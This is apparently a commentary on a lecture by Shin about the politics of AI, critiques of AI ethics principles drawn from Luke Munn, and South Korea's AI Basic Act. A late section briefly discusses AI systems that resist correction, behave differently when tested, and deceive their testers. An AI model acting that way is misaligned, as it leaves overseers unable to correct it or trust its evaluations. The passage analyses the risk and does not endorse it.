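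The comparison is extreme, but it exposes a difficulty for the cyborg picture. On Clark and Chalmers's account, a notebook or a chatbot is most clearly part of someone's mind when that person trusts it automatically. But automatic trust also makes outsourced thinking dangerous, so a chatbot looks more politically worrying as it comes closer to meeting their conditions.

The same slide lists fake news, hatred between factions, a collapse of trust, and filter bubbles and echo chambers, which leave people without a common world to argue about. Rapid change also sets individuals and generations against each other because they adapt at different speeds. Much of this predates AI, or at least chatbots, and Shin doesn't separate what AI causes from what it makes worse in the notes.

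Shin sees a problem of power behind these threats. Technology is always political, as the philosopher Andrew Feenberg argues, and a few giant companies now have a near-monopoly on designing AI's future. Shin argues that people must decide which values AI should serve and how it should enter social and political life, and must not leave that choice to a few powerful people in big technology firms. Shin then asks what kind of AI would help restore trust and build more of a common world, but the slide does not include an answer.

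### Ethics principles and what might replace them

Companies and governments have mostly responded to these risks by publishing principles. The lecture includes Floridi and Josh Cowls's finding that the many lists can be reduced to five principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. Shin then presents Luke Munn's case against such principles from *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022).

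Munn first calls the principles meaningless. Nobody opposes beneficence, but one well-known list asks AI to promote the well-being of all sentient creatures, and computing helps some of them while adding to emissions that harm others. "Sustainability" is so vague that even the oil and gas industry uses it to promote AI. Munn also calls the principles isolated, because the people who build AI learn and work in places where ethics is rarely discussed. Computer science courses that cover ethics at all may leave it to the last few sessions, if there is time.

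Finally, the principles have no means of enforcement. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review its AI projects, but the council would have had no power to veto them. Munn thinks companies like it this way, since a code of ethics improves their reputation and helps to delay regulation.

The last charge is the most serious, and the first partly depends on it. "Reasonable care" is as vague as "beneficence", but courts have given it a fairly definite meaning by deciding cases and making people pay. If no court enforces a principle, a company can define it to suit a product it has already designed.

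Munn also has some evidence that codes change little. In one experiment, researchers told software developers and students to consider their profession's code of ethics, and their decisions didn't differ from those of a control group. In interviews at five companies developing AI, a small sample, everyone agreed that ethics was important but said their development work took no account of it. The experiment shows, unsurprisingly, that reading a code does little, but it didn't test what the same code would do as part of a contract or a law.

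Shin's closing slide closely follows Munn on what to do instead, half of which is to think more broadly. Munn quotes the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who holds that an algorithm's moral properties come from the social system that uses it, not from the model itself. This resembles Shin's earlier move from properties to relations in his account of moral status. In practice, thinking more broadly means consulting the people who are most affected by AI but seldom heard, such as children and migrants.

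The other half is to think more narrowly, replacing the vague idea of ethics with measurable indicators and separate goals. Developers would have to be open about how a system works and let others monitor it. This approach would also require concrete remedies, someone responsible for each failure, and legislation. Munn's example is face analysis that misclassifies people because most of the faces in its training data have light skin. Researchers can measure the error rate for each group, and developers can reduce it with a balanced dataset.

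The example is good, but it differs greatly from the threats in the middle of the lecture. No one knows how to measure the loss of a common world, or how much a doctor's sense of achievement has shrunk. Munn warns against turning contested ideas such as fairness into technical rules, and his narrow approach runs the same risk whenever people disagree about the thing to be measured. The broad half of the answer would have to be the main response to Shin's larger worries, but its proposals are much less definite.

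### Systems that escape human control

The dangers in the lecture come from powerful companies and from people who gradually give up their own agency. Both can arise even when AI works exactly as its makers intended. Shin doesn't discuss the separate danger of a system that pursues something nobody intended and resists correction. On the opening slide, Shin quotes a headline that calls talk of doom absurd because AI is not yet as intelligent as a dog, but only as one opinion among others. A speaker at a personnel conference has many reasons to leave a subject out, so the omission is no evidence of what Shin thinks about it.

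It does limit the remedy. Democratic control of AI companies would do a lot to reduce unaccountable power, but a public laboratory could also train a system it couldn't control. Assigning responsibility determines who answers for the damage, but that helps little if nobody can stop it. Monitoring is more promising, provided the system behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Gabriel's principle also fits this case badly. A model that has learned to deceive its testers keeps that tendency in whatever society uses it, so part of the problem is inside the model.

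### Since the lecture

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, effective 22 January 2026. The act provides part of the legislation Shin calls for by making some transparency and safety duties binding.

Shin has no known public statement from 2025 or 2026 on the Act or the newer AI systems. Shin also gave an undated talk at a Konkuk University conference, which may have come before or after the lecture. The talk appears in the Academy of Mobility Humanities' *Post-apocalyptic Imagination in the Age of Extinction*. It used Floridi's philosophy of information to discuss how rapid changes in information technology alter people's surroundings and, with them, their ways of knowing. The 2016 paper covers a similar subject.
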